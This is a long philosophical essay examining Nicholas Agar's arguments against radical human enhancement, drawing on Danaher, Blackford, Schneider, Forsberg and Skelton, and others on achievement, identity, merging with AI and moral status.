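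Legislatures have to draw a line between moderate and radical enhancement, because borderline cases will eventually reach the courts. Laws usually deal with vagueness by fixing a number. Most countries let people vote at 18, although nobody's judgement matures overnight, and citizens accept the rule because the number is reasonable and known in advance. A law could limit running speed in the same way, but not general intelligence, which has no agreed scale above the human range. Lawmakers would have to either set the limit within that range, which would ban moderate enhancements too, or leave the decision to officials.

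Because doping has no undisputed definition, the World Anti-Doping Agency counts as doping whatever is on its prohibited list, as *May the blessed man win* recounts. But a list of banned substances and methods doesn't suit Agar's line between moderate and radical enhancement, which concerns results. The same brain implant might at first give its owner a slightly better memory and then, after a software update, a memory far beyond any human's.

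Lawmakers would also have to decide whether attempts count. *Vaccination against SARS-CoV-2*, which compares definitions of enhancement, raises the question of whether an intervention has to succeed or only aim at improvement. A ban that applied only to successes would come too late, because a court could not take away the enhanced intelligence. A ban on attempts would require proof of how much enhancement someone had intended. Clear cases are enough to show that moderate and radical enhancement differ, but a workable law would also need something that officials can measure before the change takes place.

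### Whether the range itself moves

Agar defines both kinds of enhancement by what is "currently" possible, so the line could move over time. In the 1790s, when Godwin and Condorcet were writing about progress, a person who could do months of calculation in a second would have seemed superhuman. Anyone with a laptop can do that now. A moderate of the 1790s who applied Agar's test might have rejected computer-aided thought as radical enhancement. Most people today would call that a mistake, and today's moderates may be making the same one about implants.

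Danaher also challenges the idea that limits give life its meaning. People have reduced famine, infectious disease and infant mortality, and it would be hard to argue that this made their lives less meaningful. This is a good answer to someone who values limits for their own sake, but it hardly affects Agar's position. Some people in the 1790s escaped all three and lived past eighty, so these gains mostly brought more people towards the top of a range that already existed.

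The top of the human range moves much more slowly than the average. Kahane and Savulescu note that nutrition, hygiene and medicine have greatly raised longevity, height and even IQ. They also describe evidence that farmers in the ancient Middle East grew chickpeas richer in tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, so people may have been altering their moods through diet for thousands of years. Yet nobody is known to have outlived Calment. The marathon record has fallen from just under three hours in 1908 to about two, a large improvement but still nowhere near fifteen minutes. Changes on this scale could affect whether a 9.2-second sprint counts as moderate or radical, but the clear cases would stay clear for a long time.

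Agar has to leave enhanced people out of the comparison. Otherwise, once one enhanced person had run a marathon in fifteen minutes, enhancing a second person to do the same would count as moderate. He cannot compare enhanced people with people never improved by technology, because on Kahane and Savulescu's account there may be none left. But he can ask what people achieve without the particular enhancement in question.

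The laptop is a harder case, because what people do with one lies far outside the range of the 1790s. Agar could reply that it has not raised its owner's own capacity, since without it the owner does sums no better than people did then. But Danaher counts cars and books as external enhancements. If tools count, radical enhancement has already happened many times, and most people are glad of it. If they don't, Agar has to explain why it matters whether the chess computer is in the skull or in a pocket, since he has argued that the degree of enhancement matters and the means do not.

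## Whether radical enhancement would take away what people value in their activities

People value activities such as playing chess, running and doing science partly for their results and partly for what the activities themselves involve. Agar thinks radical enhancement would bring more of the results but destroy much of the second kind of value, so he would stop enhancement near the top of the human range.

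### Internal and external goods

Agar takes this distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who explained it using chess. A strong player may win prize money or become famous. These are external goods, because a person could also get them by starting a business or writing songs. Planning an attack and thinking through an endgame are internal goods, which are part of the game itself and which people can have only by playing. A player who receives her moves through a hidden earpiece might still win the prize, but she would miss nearly everything that makes chess worth playing.

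Agar then applies the distinction to human capacities. In his view, their instrumental value comes from external goods and their intrinsic value from internal ones. According to McBain, Agar thinks an enhancement's value to a person depends on the balance of the two.

On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher wonders what Agar means when he writes that a capacity "yields" internal goods. A talent for strategy doesn't give anyone the satisfaction of a good plan unless they use it. Danaher thinks that capacities allow people to take part in activities, and that the internal goods belong to the activities. If he is right, a greater capacity removes an internal good only when it spoils the activity. A faster runner can still jog with friends, so her extra speed need not take away that pleasure.

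Some activities lose their appeal for people who become too good at them. Young children find noughts and crosses absorbing, but an adult who can see that careful play always ends in a draw cannot get the suspense back by trying less hard. Agar's argument is strongest for activities like this, where the enjoyment depends on the player's limits.

### The two curves

According to the objective ideal, value never falls as the degree of enhancement increases, though the gains may shrink. For example, the first 400 extra years of life might be worth more than the next 400. According to the anthropocentric ideal, value can peak and then decline. Agar doesn't claim that every capacity has a peak, and he thinks people have to judge case by case. He also regards the two ideals as different ways of measuring an enhancement, so a person can accept both.

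In symbols, let d be the degree of enhancement, E(d) the external goods it brings and I(d) the internal goods. The total value is:

V(d) = E(d) + I(d)

On Agar's view, external goods keep rising with enhancement, while internal goods rise for a time and then fall. Overall value starts to fall only when internal goods are falling faster than external goods are rising. Agar therefore has to show that internal goods decline by more than external goods grow.

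The same enhancement can be good for one person and bad for another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chess implant brings a professional 10 units of value in prize money but reduces her enjoyment by 4, leaving her better off by 6. An amateur who plays for fun might gain 1 unit and lose the same 4, leaving him worse off by 3.

Agar replies that people can get many external goods without radical enhancement, which would change the professional's calculation. As McBain puts it, people should sometimes accept the external goods that radical enhancement would bring, but it does not follow that they should enhance themselves to get them. This reply works well for a cure, which helps patients equally whoever discovers it, but less well for prize money, which goes to the winner.

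Danaher notes that someone who accepts the objective ideal can also care about internal goods. A stronger chess player sees deeper plans, so the internal goods of chess may keep growing with skill, and Agar needs a reason to expect them to decline instead.

### Why people care about feats they can imagine

Agar bases this on what he calls veridical engagement. Danaher's *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) defines people as veridically engaging with an activity when they can more or less accurately imagine themselves doing it. Agar thinks this comes in degrees, and that people lose interest in a feat as it becomes harder to imagine.

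He uses simulation theory to explain the connection. The theory holds that people understand one another by running a rough copy of the other person's mental processes in their own minds. The philosopher Gregory Currie has used it to explain how readers engage with fiction, and it may also help explain why people imagine animals as having human thoughts. McBain gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi. Anyone who has kicked a ball has some idea of what Messi experiences, but not of what a robotic super-Messi would experience.

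Agar's own example from sport is the marathon. After Haile Gebrselassie won in Berlin in 2008 in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds, people argued about whether anyone would soon run the distance in under two hours. Agar thinks they cared because they could relate to the achievement. He contrasts this with running aided by respirocytes, tiny robots proposed by Robert Freitas that would carry oxygen in the blood, as haemoglobin does. Respirocytes might let a person sprint for 15 minutes or more. Runners who had them might need a 262-mile race to test them, and Agar expects people to find that race less exciting.

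Danaher thinks he can imagine the enhanced marathon by combining two things he can already imagine, sprinting and running for a long time. He suspects that people can also imagine a very long life as more of what they already have. Agar could reply that combining experiences this way may give the wrong result. People know that sprinting hurts and that they soon have to stop, but a runner with respirocytes might feel neither the pain nor the need to stop.

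Chess is a better example for Agar, and Danaher agrees with him about it. Kasparov plays far better than his fans, but they can read his notes on a game and understand what he was trying to do. Agar adds that Kasparov, as a young player, must once have been about as good as his fans are now, so they can see how someone at their level could come to play as he does. Nobody can see how a person could come to play like Deep Blue, because anyone who tried to copy its method would do it very poorly.

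Danaher's main objection is that all of this describes what interests people, whereas Agar set out to show what is good for them. Agar could treat people's boredom with superhuman feats as an intuition about value, but simulation theory would then only explain where the intuition came from, and the explanation may even weaken it. If people don't value something because they can't imagine it, their lack of interest may show only that it is unfamiliar. Someone who can't read music can't imagine what a conductor hears when reading a score in silence, but would be wrong to conclude that the experience is worth nothing to the conductor.

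Agar concedes that superhuman feats may have intrinsic value, and that enhanced people might find their new powers thrilling, as adults enjoy things that mean nothing to children. But he claims that these feats lack intrinsic value for ordinary people now. According to *Weak transhumanism*, he argues that people should judge radical enhancement by their current values, not by those a hypothetical enhanced person would have.

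Even if Agar is right that people can't imagine the goods radical enhancement would bring, this only leaves them without a reason to pursue those goods. For the new life to be worse than the old one, he also needs to show that people would lose goods they already have.

### Whether old pleasures would survive

In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) argues that many of the experiences people care about most "assume human-level capacities". He gives the example of Jane Austen's novels, which people value for what they reveal about human beings. A reader with a vastly greater intellect might see through every character immediately and find the misunderstandings as dull as an adult finds noughts and crosses.

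Davies is less pessimistic in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*. He discusses a music lover who loses interest in Bach after enhancement and turns to music too complex for anyone now to imagine. She would probably still love music. Davies also notes that highly intelligent people enjoy simple things as long as they have other stimulation. Someone who reads difficult poetry may still like to play push-pin, an old children's game, from time to time.

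Davies gives good reason to doubt that enhancement would wipe out every old pleasure, but some goods are more vulnerable than others. Suspense and the satisfaction of solving a hard puzzle depend on what a person can't yet see, while the taste of food and the beauty of a tune depend on it less or not at all. If radical enhancement removed mainly the goods that depend on difficulty, how much a person lost would depend on whether new difficulties replaced the old ones.

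Radically enhanced people could probably replace the activities they outgrow with new ones. People clever enough to find today's mathematics boring could look for harder mathematics, and runners with respirocytes could enter a longer race. Adults who lose interest in noughts and crosses can take up chess, and few regret it. Agar replies that the comparison with growing up works only for someone who expects to make the change. Most children want to become adults and are excited by the things their parents do. But most adults don't expect to become posthuman, meaning so radically enhanced that they no longer count as human, and Agar sees no reason for them to accept the judgement of a posthuman self they may never become.

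This answer works for people who are content as they are, but it is much weaker against someone like Kurzweil, who looks forward to enhancement as a child looks forward to growing up. Agar himself writes that adults who do expect radical cognitive enhancement should make choices they could justify to the better-informed selves they will become.

### The chess computer in the brain

A player with a chess computer implanted in her brain could compete with Deep Blue on equal terms, but Agar thinks she would lose the valuable experience, which Kasparov had, of developing her talent over many years. Agar also thinks the game would lose its point if every player had the same implant.

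How much she loses depends on what the implant does. If it tells her the best move, she is in the same position as the player with the earpiece. She no longer plans anything, so she loses the internal goods, a conclusion that does not depend on simulation theory. She would also contribute little to the result, because her best policy would be to play whatever the implant chose. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, describes how chess programs became so strong that grandmasters who worked with them became a hindrance.

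An implant might instead expand a chess player's own thinking, so that she consciously considered millions of positions. She would still be planning, though in a way nobody can now imagine, and she might enjoy it enormously. The game would keep its point as long as players could still make mistakes or judge positions differently, but it would become as trivial as noughts and crosses if the implants could calculate every possible game.

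Agar's worry about the lost years of development also applies to enhancements that he accepts. An implant that made a beginner as good as Kasparov, but no better, would be moderate, yet the beginner would still skip the years of learning. A radically enhanced child, by contrast, might spend decades developing abilities far beyond Kasparov's. Agar's distinction between moderate and radical enhancement concerns only the level of skill people reach, which is a separate question from whether they earn it slowly.

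### Achievement and effort

Bioconservatives have long complained that enhancement makes success too easy. Sandel argues that hitting seventy home runs through training is a greater achievement than hitting them on steroids. The more a player relies on drugs, the more people's admiration "shifts from the player to his pharmacist". The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could turn its users into whatever kind of person they wanted to be, and made the related point that anyone who could keep using it would have no limits left to struggle against.

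In *Achievement and Enhancement* (Canadian Journal of Philosophy, 2020), Forsberg and Skelton examine three versions of the complaint that enhancement threatens achievement. They start from the common view that an achievement must be difficult and that the person must bring it about competently, not by luck.

In the first version, enhancement removes the difficulty. Forsberg and Skelton imagine Nigel, a violinist who takes an enhancement that enables him to play Paganini's caprices as easily as the violinist Jascha Heifetz did. If achievements require effort, Nigel's performance is not one, but by the same reasoning neither was Heifetz's. Enhancement rarely removes all effort, though. Forsberg and Skelton also imagine Susan, a distracted student who takes a drug to help her concentrate, continues to study very hard and becomes a physicist. Becoming a physicist is still an achievement. It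 might have been a greater one without the drug, but running shoes, private tutors and natural talent also reduce effort, and people don't usually think that these ruin an achievement.

The second version is that the enhancement, not the person, causes the success. This is plausible for Larry, who tends to give to heart-warming but ineffective charities until someone puts a moral enhancement in his tea and he starts giving to the best charities without knowing why. It is much less plausible for Bill, who chooses a brain implant to help him resist prejudices that limit his giving, understands what it does and still has to work at being generous. Forsberg and Skelton also consider a swimmer with fins and a reshaped head. She may share the achievement of her speed with the designers, but athletes already share their achievements with coaches and teammates.

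In the third version, enhanced people still achieve things, but their achievements are hollow. But if achievements are valuable because they involve difficulty and competence, anything that qualifies as an achievement has some of that value. Effort also isn't always worth having. A headache makes it harder to write a paper, but a writer who takes a pill for it doesn't seem to lose anything. Forsberg and Skelton conclude that enhancement can sometimes reduce an achievement, but that it poses no unusual threat.

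Their account helps explain what is wrong with an implant that announces chess moves. According to a leading theory of competence by Gwen Bradford, a person must know enough about how her actions bring about the result. The player knows little more than that the implant is reliable, so the victory belongs mostly to the implant's programmers. The fifteen-minute marathon is harder to judge. If difficulty means effort, running it might be no achievement for someone with respirocytes, while finishing the 262-mile race would be. Hasko von Kriegstein proposes that something is difficult if most adults of average ability would fail at it. By that test, a fifteen-minute marathon would be an achievement even for a runner who found it easy.

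Much of this is compatible with Agar's position. Forsberg and Skelton discuss enhancement in general, with examples such as blood doping and drugs that improve concentration, and several of their cases would be moderate by his definition. He agrees with them that using technology does not in itself spoil an activity. He could also accept that the 262-mile race is a real achievement for the enhanced runner and still deny that this gives an ordinary person a reason to become her. But he would have trouble using the loss of effort or achievement as an extra argument against radical enhancement, because they show that enhanced people could have both.

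### Science that ordinary people could not follow

Agar's argument about science depends on idealisation, which means deliberately simplifying the world to make it easier to explain. A physicist may treat a planet as a single point, or ignore friction when describing a ball rolling down a slope. These descriptions are false in detail, but they leave out what matters least and are simple enough for human minds to use.

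According to *Weak transhumanism*, Agar expects radically enhanced scientists to idealise more accurately. Because they could keep track of far more detail, they would need to leave less out, so their theories would be closer to the truth. Those theories might also be too complicated for any unenhanced scientist to understand. Unenhanced scientists would recognise that the enhanced ones knew better, but would not grasp what they had found, even about humanity's origins and place in the universe. Agar thinks they would find this deeply unsatisfying. In MacIntyre's terms, they would still benefit from external goods such as new medicines but lose the internal good of understanding.

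Only the unenhanced lose out here. The enhanced scientists understand more than anyone before them, so the internal goods of science have increased for them. This is therefore a poor argument for a scientist to refuse radical enhancement for her own sake. At most, it gives her a reason to prefer that nobody be enhanced.

It may even give her a reason to accept. Blackford recalls a suggestion in a 1984 book by the philosopher Jonathan Glover that people might one day reach the limit of their ability to understand the universe. If so, their descendants might be grateful to a generation that had decided to raise human intelligence. Likewise, if superhuman AI produces the theories, unenhanced scientists would be unable to follow the best science even if no one were enhanced, and radical enhancement could be a way to recover the understanding that Agar values.

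The loss may also be smaller than he suggests. Most people already rely on physics they can't follow, and many of them enjoy learning simplified versions of it. Enhanced scientists could write explanations for everyone else, as Kasparov annotates games for his fans. But readers would not be discovering anything themselves, and discovery may be what working scientists value most.

### Species relativism

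In *Humanity's End*, Agar defended his general position as species relativism. As Blackford explains, this is the view that what one species rightly finds worthwhile may be worthless to another. Danaher set out the argument against radical enhancement in five steps in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011):

1. Humans should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what does not.
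2. Experiences and ways of life that one species properly values may lack value for another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. It may therefore create beings whose experiences and ways of life lack value for humans.
5. Humans should therefore not pursue radical enhancement.

Danaher supplied the first step because Agar leaves it unstated. The conclusion also goes further than the earlier steps, which show only that something bad may happen. Agar reaches it by using the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental policy. Roughly, under this principle people should avoid an action that has even a small chance of a particularly bad result, and the action's supporters must prove that the result won't occur.

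Danaher doesn't object to using the principle, but he points out, following Neil Manson, that it is only a template. Anyone who uses it has to say how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what people should then do. Agar had not done this in the part of the book Danaher was discussing. The principle is also hard to apply to superhuman AI, since Altman and Chalmers fear that people who stay unenhanced could face conflict or extinction. If a small chance of disaster is enough to rule out a choice, the principle may rule out both enhancement and staying unenhanced.

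Agar also has to explain why the boundary of a species matters. He uses the biological definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and thinks radically enhanced people would probably stop breeding with everyone else. Blackford doubts this because he thinks the barriers would be mostly psychological, and perhaps no greater than those that already exist between people of different cultures or classes. Someone who lived for centuries might go on marrying ordinary people and having children with them. Blackford adds that Agar's worries about long life, such as a greater fear of death, would be just as serious if the people living longer were still human.

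Blackford also doubts that there are many values that all humans share. People nearly everywhere love their children and want their societies to be secure, but they differ greatly in how much they care about physical skill or understanding the world. If humans do share more values than these, one may be a wish to escape human limits. Agar agrees that people want longer lives and greater abilities, but he worries that radical enhancement would satisfy those wishes at the expense of their other ones.

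Davies thinks Agar's argument would be better if it relied on how important a value is to the person who holds it, rather than on species. He imagines a young radical who fears that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. She would still be human, but she has reason to resist the change because it would destroy commitments that matter to her. Agar's example comes from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn people into contented "pod people" without emotions. Agar thinks there is nothing objectively bad about being a pod person, but that a human would be making a mistake to become one. Davies replies that it might not be so bad for someone who was deeply troubled by his emotions and wanted to be rid of them.

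Agar's letter to Danaher comes close to this view. He writes that there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman, or about being a chimpanzee, but that "my particular values" would make it wrong for him to become either. In this form, his argument doesn't need a list of universal human values or a theory of species, but it applies to fewer people. Someone who loves chess, novels and science as they are, and would lose more by giving them up than she would gain, has a good reason to refuse radical enhancement. Someone who would happily exchange them for something unknown can accept everything Agar says about internal goods and still choose it.

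Agar sees nothing wrong with preferring to have human children, but he makes an exception even for people who share his values. If having posthuman children were the only way to avoid the apocalypse, he writes, "then I say go for it". In his case for merging, Altman assumes that a similar situation is coming.

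## Identity, changed values and moral status after radical enhancement

A person who gives up chess and novels for the unknown pleasures of a radically enhanced life benefits only if she survives the change. Agar doubts that she would, at least in the sense that matters most to her. He also thinks that her later satisfaction would be a poor guide to whether she had chosen well. Finally, he thinks that radical enhancement would put the people who refused it at greater risk.

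### Memory and the sense of self

In an article for IEET, Danaher explains that Agar's argument works with either of two senses of identity. Metaphysical identity is what makes someone the same person over time, while evaluative identity is whatever makes her continued existence worth having. Agar assumes the psychological continuity view, which holds that a person continues through an overlapping chain of memories, beliefs and desires. Its main rival, animalism, holds that a person continues as long as the same living organism does. Danaher suspects that animalists have even more reason to worry about extreme cases, since uploading a mind would destroy the organism.

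As Danaher sets it out, Agar's argument has three premises:

1. Autobiographical memories, meaning people's memories of the events of their own lives, are integral to their identities.
2. People draw on their present knowledge, skills and interests to reconstruct these memories.
3. Radical enhancement could change that background so much that people would be unable, or unwilling, to reconstruct their old memories.

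Radical enhancement could undermine identity. Agar claims only that this is a risk worth avoiding, so he doesn't have to show that it would always happen.

Memory researchers think that the brain stores an outline of an event and fills in the rest during recall. Agar illustrates this with Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease and reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar suspects that Reagan's brain still held traces of his presidency, but that he had lost the background knowledge he needed to piece them together.

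A radically enhanced person would know a great deal but might lose interest in things they once valued. Danaher was proud of having cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote his article, but an enhanced Danaher might find the ride too trivial to remember. Agar's example is Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, who comes from a society with roughly sixteenth-century technology. She becomes far stronger and faster, senses radio waves, operates machines by thought and switches off pain at will. She then cares less and less about who she used to be. Danaher points out that she had other reasons to lose interest, because her people were backward and patriarchal.

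Reagan could not remember, whereas Anaplian can remember but doesn't much care. A woman who never thinks about her schooldays has not ceased to exist, so Anaplian's indifference is weak evidence that enhancement would end a person in the metaphysical sense. It is better evidence that enhancement threatens evaluative identity. Davies discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that people's sense of who they are depends on the particular things they care about. If a father wants a sharper mind so that he can do more for his children, and the enhancement leaves him indifferent to them, he has lost his reason for wanting it.

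Fleck, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks there is little evidence for the prediction about memory. Agar makes the related claim that keeping one's identity for two hundred years "just doesn't seem part of the design specification" of human memory. Fleck replies that the same technology might strengthen people's memories and the links between them. Psychological continuity also requires only an overlapping chain of memories. A woman of two hundred could remember being 150, and at 150 she could have remembered being a hundred, even if she now remembers nothing of her first century. In his letter to Danaher, Agar accepts that his argument about long lives gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension.

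Brain devices already in use provide some evidence about changes in the sense of self. *Weak transhumanism*, by Cian Brennan, describes research on deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain relieve the symptoms of conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Some patients develop new traits, feel unlike themselves and wonder whether they or the device are responsible. Brennan thinks people who sought enhancement would cope better because they could prepare for psychological changes, but he admits that nobody has the data to confirm this. The finding is awkward for moderates as well as transhumanists, because these patients only wanted relief from an illness. A device may therefore disturb someone's sense of self without any radical gain in ability.

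### The comparison with growing up

Children also turn into people with very different interests, and nobody thinks growing up kills them. Brennan adds that the average adult remembers nothing from before age three. If losing all memory of those years doesn't harm identity, it isn't obvious why an enhanced adult's fading interest in her past should.

Agar replies that radical enhancement would disrupt a person's psychology more than growing up does, and that an adult has authority over her own life that a child lacks. Responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however good the child's reasons sound, because her adult self will be better informed and would probably reject the choice. On this account, radical enhancement would replace commitments made by someone entitled to make them, which growing up does not do.

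Danaher asked whether this authority comes from an adult's abilities or simply from being an adult. Agar answered that it comes from the rational capacities that normal adults possess, even when they use them badly. But a radically enhanced person would have greater rational capacities, and so would seem to have authority over the adult she used to be. Agar replied that this applies only to people who expect to be enhanced, which protects those who have decided to refuse but doesn't help anyone who is still deciding.

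He has another argument for them, which he calls the regress problem. If the better-informed later self has the authority and enhancement never ends, every enhanced self will have a cleverer successor, and nobody would ever reach the equivalent of adulthood. Danaher calls this condition perpetual childhood in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014).

People could avoid the regress by stopping after one enhancement. Ordinary adults also live with a mild version of it, since a woman of fifty may think she was foolish at thirty without concluding that she was a child. How serious the regress is depends largely on how quickly the changes come, because people can marry, raise children and finish a career's work under one set of values in twenty years but not in one.

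The regress is a more serious problem for someone who merges to keep up with AI. On Kitamura's arithmetic, one upgrade would not keep them level for long, so they would have to keep upgrading as long as AI kept improving. Their commitments would always be provisional, and how long each set lasted would depend on the pace of AI development.

Agar still allows exceptions. Danaher suggested that radical enhancement might be the only way to avoid death, and Agar agreed that people may reasonably accept a risk of death to escape a greater one, as when someone jumps from an out-of-control car heading for a cliff. The identity argument is therefore weakest against Altman, who fears a conflict between species, and strongest against people who would merge to protect their income or standing.

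### Whether a person could survive merging with AI

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks people who merge with AI may die without knowing it. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, she argues that nobody can sensibly decide whether to merge without some view of what a person is. Kurzweil and Bostrom favour patternism, which holds that a person is the pattern of information processing in her brain and so could survive a move to a computer that ran the same pattern. Brain-based materialists think a person is her physical brain and body, so she could not survive the move. On the no-self view, the self is an illusion, so there is nobody to survive in any case.

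Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to test patternism. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to scan his brain and recreate his mind in an android. He expects to wake up in the new body. Instead he climbs out of the scanner, still with his tumour, and learns he will live out his days in a colony on the moon while the android takes over his legal identity. The android and the man have the same pattern, so patternism implies that both are Jake. Schneider thinks this is impossible, because they are two people in two places, like identical twins. She calls this the reduplication problem.

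A patternist could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake walked from the laboratory to a spaceship, whereas the android's path began somewhere else, so the man on the moon is the real Jake. But then the scan would not have saved anyone, and few people would buy one if they knew this. Schneider concludes that uploading could kill the people it was meant to preserve.

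The table applies these theories to an implant added to a living brain, to the gradual replacement of neurons that Chalmers describes, and to a scan like Jake's.

| Theory | Implant in a living brain | Gradual replacement of neurons | Scan and copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patternism | Survives if the pattern stays similar enough | Survives if the pattern stays similar enough | Survives, but so could any number of copies |
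| Patternism with a continuous path | Survives if the pattern stays similar enough | Survives if the pattern stays similar enough | Does not survive |
| Brain-based materialism | Survives while the brain remains | Does not survive | Does not survive |
| No-self view | No self to survive | No self to survive | No self to survive |

The *Mindscan* case is therefore a good objection to copying but not to implants. Musk and Kurzweil both describe connecting a living brain to outside computers, which would leave only one candidate for being the original person. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider raises a different worry about implants. She imagines someone who adds a chip to improve her working memory, years later adds another that connects her to the internet, and keeps going. She asks at what point the person stops being herself. Patternism gives no clear answer. Learning a language also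 changes a person's pattern, so a patternist has to say how much change is too much.

Her argument also assumes that survival requires being one and the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit denied that this is what matters. On his view, a person can have what she cares about in survival even if the relation to her future self is not one-to-one, for example if she had two successors. Someone who agreed with Parfit might see the android as nearly as good as survival, particularly if a tumour were about to kill the original anyway.

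Schneider also fears that radical enhancement could end a person's consciousness. If computer chips cannot support consciousness, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would leave a body that behaved normally but had no experiences. Nobody knows whether chips can support it, and asking the merged person wouldn't settle the question, because she would remember her earlier life and report that the operation had gone well either way.

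### Being glad afterwards

The pod people in the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* keep their memories and change only in their values, so Agar's argument about memory doesn't apply to them. As Fleck describes it, they lose love, ambition and faith, but also rejection, failure and the fear of hell. They find life much better, cooperate easily and set about converting everyone else. If later approval were enough to justify a change, these conversions would be justified.

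Agar calls this kind of change transformative. In the definition Blackford quotes, a transformative change alters someone's mental or physical characteristics in a way that warrants a significant change in how she values her experiences, beliefs or achievements. For example, a woman who can now run a marathon in fifteen minutes is warranted in being less impressed by her old time of four hours, but her new judgement gives her earlier self no reason to regard the four-hour marathon as worthless.

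Later approval is weak evidence that a choice was right for another reason. A woman who refuses radical enhancement will probably be glad she did, because she will still have the values that led her to refuse, but if she accepts, she will probably be glad of that too. Since she would probably approve of either choice, she can't use her later approval to decide between them.

Danaher compares the choice to a game against one's future self. A young person who thinks about her life as a whole would rather not become a smoker, but she knows that once addicted she will want to smoke. In his illustration, the future smoker values smoking at 1 and abstaining at −1, while her present self values the same long-term outcomes at −1 and 1. The present self should not leave the decision to someone with opposite preferences, so she either never starts or binds herself in advance, as Ulysses did before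 he heard the Sirens. The comparison favours Agar because smoking is harmful and many smokers wish they had never started, whereas the people in the film are content.

The present self can be wrong too. Fleck notes that white Southerners in the United States resisted racial integration because it threatened their values. They were wrong to resist, even though integration would indeed change their society's values. Romans may have seen the early Christians as dangerously brainwashed, and Americans in the 1950s thought the same of communists. Fleck wonders whether Agar is in a similar position. It would help to know whether the changed person can still understand her old values and weigh them against the new ones. The people in the film cannot, which is one reason their enthusiasm counts for little. A radically enhanced person could presumably do so very well if she tried.

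*Transformative Experience*, a book by the philosopher L. A. Paul, gives a general account of such choices. A transformative experience teaches people something they could learn only by undergoing it, and changes the standards by which they judge it. Someone deciding whether to have one must therefore choose which should matter more, in Paul's words: "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?"

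Blackford thinks people can decide by their present preferences and still choose to change. They already make transformative choices when they have children, join the army or train as doctors, knowing that their priorities will shift. Agar's case would be straightforward if people valued keeping all their present values, but most want some room to grow. Blackford also applies the point to societies. If earlier generations had foreseen that their descendants would abandon many sexual taboos and many of the old reasons for going to war, they might have prevented changes that now look beneficial.

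Blackford adds a qualification that helps Agar's case. A medical student has met doctors and has a rough idea of what she will become. Nobody has met a radically enhanced person, so the choice is "doubly unknown", because it would transform the chooser in a way that nobody has observed. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiring to a particular role and setting off on an adventure, like a young American who goes to Europe to find herself. He thinks radical enhancement would for now be a risky adventure, and prefers to proceed in small steps.

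The first radically enhanced people would remove some of this uncertainty. But their testimony would have the same weakness as the testimony of the people in the film, who also recommend the change enthusiastically. An observer would learn more from how the enhanced people behaved, such as whether they still looked after their parents or kept up old friendships. Agar mentions John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich Cuckoos*, in which human parents cannot relate to children whose minds are far beyond theirs.

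Predictions about how values would change are mostly guesses. Agar and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey expect that people who no longer aged would become so afraid of accidents that they would give up ordinary pleasures such as driving fast cars. Fleck answers that tens of thousands of young people already do dangerous things although they have decades to lose. Blackford suspects that de Grey's own fear of driving is a personal quirk. He also doubts the philosopher Bernard Williams's claim that an immortal life would end in unbearable boredom, since appetites such as hunger and sexual desire renew themselves.

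### Choosing without knowing which goods matter

In a 2016 conference paper on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher reads Agar's case as an argument from uncertainty. The uncertainty can be factual, as when a farmer doesn't know whether a drug that cures nine sick animals in ten will kill his. It can also be moral, as when a diner thinks that eating meat is probably acceptable but accepts some chance that it is gravely wrong. Ordering the steak would get her a slightly better dinner at the risk of doing something terrible, while the chickpea curry carries almost no risk. The curry therefore looks like the better choice, even if she can't put exact odds on the risks.

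Danaher thinks Agar sees a similar imbalance. Whether or not radical enhancement would bring new internal goods, people would lose the internal goods they already have, and they could use tools to get external goods such as cures. Refusing radical enhancement therefore looks safe.

This depends on how good the new internal goods might be. Let L be the value of the goods a person would lose, G the value of the new ones, and p the chance that the new ones exist. Enhancing is better on average only if:

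pG > L, or p > L/G

If the new goods were worth one and a half times the old ones, a person would need to be more than two-thirds sure of getting them to justify giving up the old ones. If they were worth ten times as much, the break-even chance would be 10%. Agar can reply that G, the value of the new goods, is small for ordinary people because they should judge those goods by their present values. But someone who already longs for posthuman music or mathematics might reasonably give G a high value.

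Danaher rejects the argument because he doesn't think refusing enhancement is safe. AI and other machines take over work that gives people satisfaction as well as income, so they can destroy existing internal goods without changing anyone's brain. If a person would lose half of L anyway, the chance she needs for enhancement to make sense falls by half. He suggests that radical enhancement might even help people keep activities that machines would otherwise take from them.

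### Whether enhanced people would count for more

Moral status is how much a being counts morally in its own right, and it limits what others may do to that being. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that radical enhancement could create "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people, and that creating them would be wrong. His concern is for the people left behind. He does not object here to making people kinder or more cooperative, which would improve their behaviour without raising their moral status.

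The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that post-persons are possible because he treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and be held to account has passed it, and being better at these things doesn't raise their moral status. A brilliant judge has no stronger right to life than a dull one. Agar replies that such thresholds may be weak, meaning that moderate differences in ability don't affect status but very large ones do. He compares them to the placement test at a Spanish school. Students in the intermediate class get the same lessons although some know more than others, but a student who knows far more belongs in the advanced class. The whole range of human ability might similarly fall within one level of moral status.

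Buchanan also objects that nobody can describe what would qualify a being for higher moral status. Agar thinks this is to be expected, because if the qualification is a mental capacity, anyone who fully understood it would already have it. Similarly, someone who truly understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the key steps of the proof. Agar would defer to cleverer beings on the matter, as he does to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

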